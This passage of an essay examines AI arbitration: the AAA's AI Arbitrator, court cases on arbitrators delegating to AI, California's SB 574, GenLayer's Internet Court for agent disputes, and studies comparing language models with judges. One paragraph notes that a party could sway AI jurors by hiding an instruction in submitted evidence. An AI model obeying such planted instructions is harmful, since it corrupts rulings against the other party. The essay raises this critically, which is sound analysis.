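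A human arbitrator is involved, but it is hard to tell how much the arbitrator does. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Arbitrator* page says that only the human decides. The AI also selects the arbitrator from the AAA's list, although a party can object and get a replacement. The parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't find out whether the arbitrator rewrote it or approved it with little review. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticises the AAA for not publishing firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the case. The AAA could easily let the parties judge this for themselves by showing them the draft with the final award.

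The arbitrator is responsible for catching the AI's mistakes, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. But the rules exempt the arbitrator and the AAA from liability, so a party who discovers a mistake too late can't claim damages from either.

The AAA advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a different time saving from the AAA, a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40–50%. The AAA's page doesn't give the number of cases used to calculate its percentages, and parties who opt in may have simpler disputes than those who don't. Even with the savings, the filing fee is larger than our tenant's deposit. Part of the fee pays the human arbitrator, so requiring one in every case makes arbitration too expensive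 for the smallest disputes.

### When has an arbitrator delegated the decision?

Parties who appoint an arbitrator are entitled to that person's judgment. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the company behind the Steam games store argued that he hadn't received the arbitrator's own judgment. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the last briefs. LaPaglia alleged that the award contained facts nobody had put in evidence, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

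This was weak evidence, since a person can also write 29 pages in 15 days. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) points out that LaPaglia relied partly on a ChatGPT response stating that the award was probably AI-generated. In December 2025, the federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring it there on other grounds. It did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

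The Quebec Superior Court addressed this question in April 2026, when it annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

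A challenger in the United States might do worse on the same facts. Federal law lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but the court generally can't examine the reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a hallucinated citation alone would probably not be enough to set an award aside. A losing party would have to prove that the arbitrator had handed the decision to an AI, and the best evidence of that is usually on the arbitrator's computer.

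From 1 January 2027, a California statute bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. An earlier version of the bill would also have made judges disclose their reliance on generative AI, but the legislature removed that requirement.

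The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and it had good reason to. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that, under the January draft, arbitrations in California could not use the AI Arbitrator. The AAA can reply that its human arbitrator makes the whole decision and the AI only helps, but its own phrase "preliminary decision" weakens that reply. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) describes the boundary between assistance and delegation as unresolved. The ban may also conflict with the federal law that protects arbitration agreements, and Horton expects a categorical ban to be challenged on that ground.

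These rules all assume a human arbitrator who might delegate. Some countries also require the arbitrator to be human. In domestic arbitration, France's civil procedure code allows only a natural person (a human rather than a company) to arbitrate, and the Dutch code has a similar rule. Another French law forbids online arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data. English law doesn't expressly require a human, but it makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it at the arbitrator's death, which suggests that Parliament did not have software in mind. The US statute doesn't define arbitration. Amy Schmitz, another law professor whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, doubts that an award would be enforceable if no human signed it.

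### The Internet Court

A tribunal that controls the money has less need for an enforceable award. On 10 July 2026, 27 companies launched the Internet Court, a shared technical standard for disputes between AI agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). AI agents are programs that make deals on behalf of people or businesses. The GenLayer Foundation, which develops a blockchain with AI models built into it, leads the project.

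Suppose a letting agency's AI agent hires a cleaning firm's agent for €300, and they disagree about whether the cleaner came. A smart contract holds the money, and GenLayer picks validators at random to judge the evidence with language models, without any person taking part. In DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, Riudor confirms that AI handles everything and calls the result a "synthetic jurisdiction". In March, the marketplace Heurist (2026) listed agent instructions describing a version on a test network, where the tokens have no real value.

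GenLayer's *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* justifies the project by claiming that ordinary courts cost at least $100,000, don't enforce across borders and are closed to AI agents. The first two claims are wrong as general statements, since a small claim can cost €100 and the EU has a procedure for cross-border small claims. The third is true but matters little, because the business behind an agent can sue. GenLayer is right, though, that hardly anyone will sue a firm on another continent over €300.

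AI jurors on a panel may be less independent of one another than they appear. As in Kleros, extra votes help little when the voters make the same mistakes, and models trained on similar data probably share many. A party can also manipulate the models through the evidence, for example by hiding an instruction in a document. A trick that fools a model can work in every case until somebody notices, whereas one that fools a human juror may fail with the next.

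### Do language models judge as well as judges?

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and did not follow precedent. The researchers changed the model's instructions but could not get it to behave more like the judges.

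In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, on a road-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. The main issue was which state's law applied. GPT-5 chose the answer the researchers considered legally correct every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a language model can apply a known rule consistently, which matters a lot to a tenant who wants the same treatment as the neighbours. They don't establish that following the rule gave the better outcome. A judge who departs from precedent may be prejudiced, or may have noticed that the precedent fits the case badly, and an agreement score can't distinguish the two. High agreement with past rulings can also be very easy to achieve. If landlords won 70% of past deposit cases, a program that always chose the landlord would agree with the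 courts 70% of the time.

Both experiments also supplied the facts. In the deposit dispute, the law is simple, but it is hard to find out whether the wall was wet and why. An AI that reads only the file can't inspect the wall, but neither can an adjudicator who decides on documents.

The experiments also bear on whether an appeal court could review an AI's reasons. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. But the judges in the original war-crimes experiment also gave written reasons that didn't mention the defendant's character, which had apparently influenced them. An AI has the advantage that an expert can delete the mention of the shower from the file, run the model again several times and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a judge. This test works only if the operator has kept the exact model, its instructions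 and the evidence, so a contract that sends disputes to an AI should require the operator to keep them.

### Who should decide first?

One option is for an AI to decide and for the loser to have a right of appeal to a human. The other is for a human to decide every case with an AI's help. Suppose that an AI ruling costs €5 and is wrong in 10% of cases, while a human adjudicator costs €100 and is wrong in 7%, both in a first decision and on appeal. Suppose also that one in ten of those who rightly lost before the AI appeal anyway. For 1,000 contested deposits, the results are:

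| Arrangement | Human decisions | Total cost | Wrong results left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human decides every case | 1,000 | €100,000 | 70 |
| AI decides, and 50% of those wrongly defeated appeal | 140 | €19,000 | 60 |
| AI decides, and 30% of those wrongly defeated appeal | 120 | €17,000 | 78 |

If more than about 39% of the people who wrongly lose their case then appeal, starting with the AI leaves fewer errors as well as costing less. With fewer appeals, starting with a human leaves fewer errors, but in the last row each additional error prevented costs about €10,000, which makes no sense when the dispute is over a €1,200 deposit.

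But the adjudicator has to decide the appeal afresh. If they see the AI's ruling and correct only 44% of its mistakes, as the experts who checked the teaching videos did, 84 wrong results remain even if half of those who wrongly lost file an appeal. A letting agency with hundreds of cases will also learn when an appeal is worthwhile, while a tenant with only one case may give up.

If a human decides first, nobody needs to know about a right or make the effort to use it. But if the human signs whatever the AI drafts, the parties get an AI decision with no appeal, which is worse than an openly automated ruling that they can challenge. The AAA's procedure carries this risk because the arbitrator can't revisit the merits after signing. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, quotes Omer Er, a New York lawyer who wants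 the arbitrator to actively edit the draft rather than passively endorse it. However, a party who never sees the AI's draft can't check whether the arbitrator has done this.

Consent is a good reason to allow an AI ruling between two businesses that understand the system and could have chosen another. It is a weaker reason when a tenant had to accept AI rulings to get the flat. Even if the tenant agrees to an AI ruling only after a dispute has started, they should still be able to appeal to a human, because they can't judge in advance how the model will treat the evidence.

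The stakes should count for more than consent. If a wrong ruling can leave a family without its home, avoiding one more error seems worth the €10,000 it takes. A human should therefore decide an eviction before anyone changes the locks, even if the tenant agreed otherwise in the lease, and should see the evidence before reading any AI draft.

The type of party matters mainly because it roughly indicates whether the consent was real and whether the loser can bear the loss. It will become a less reliable indicator as consumers begin to use AI agents. If a tenant's agent finds a flat and accepts a clause sending disputes to the Internet Court, both negotiators are programs, but the tenant still loses the deposit. The tenant should keep a consumer's rights, including the right to refuse the AI tribunal.
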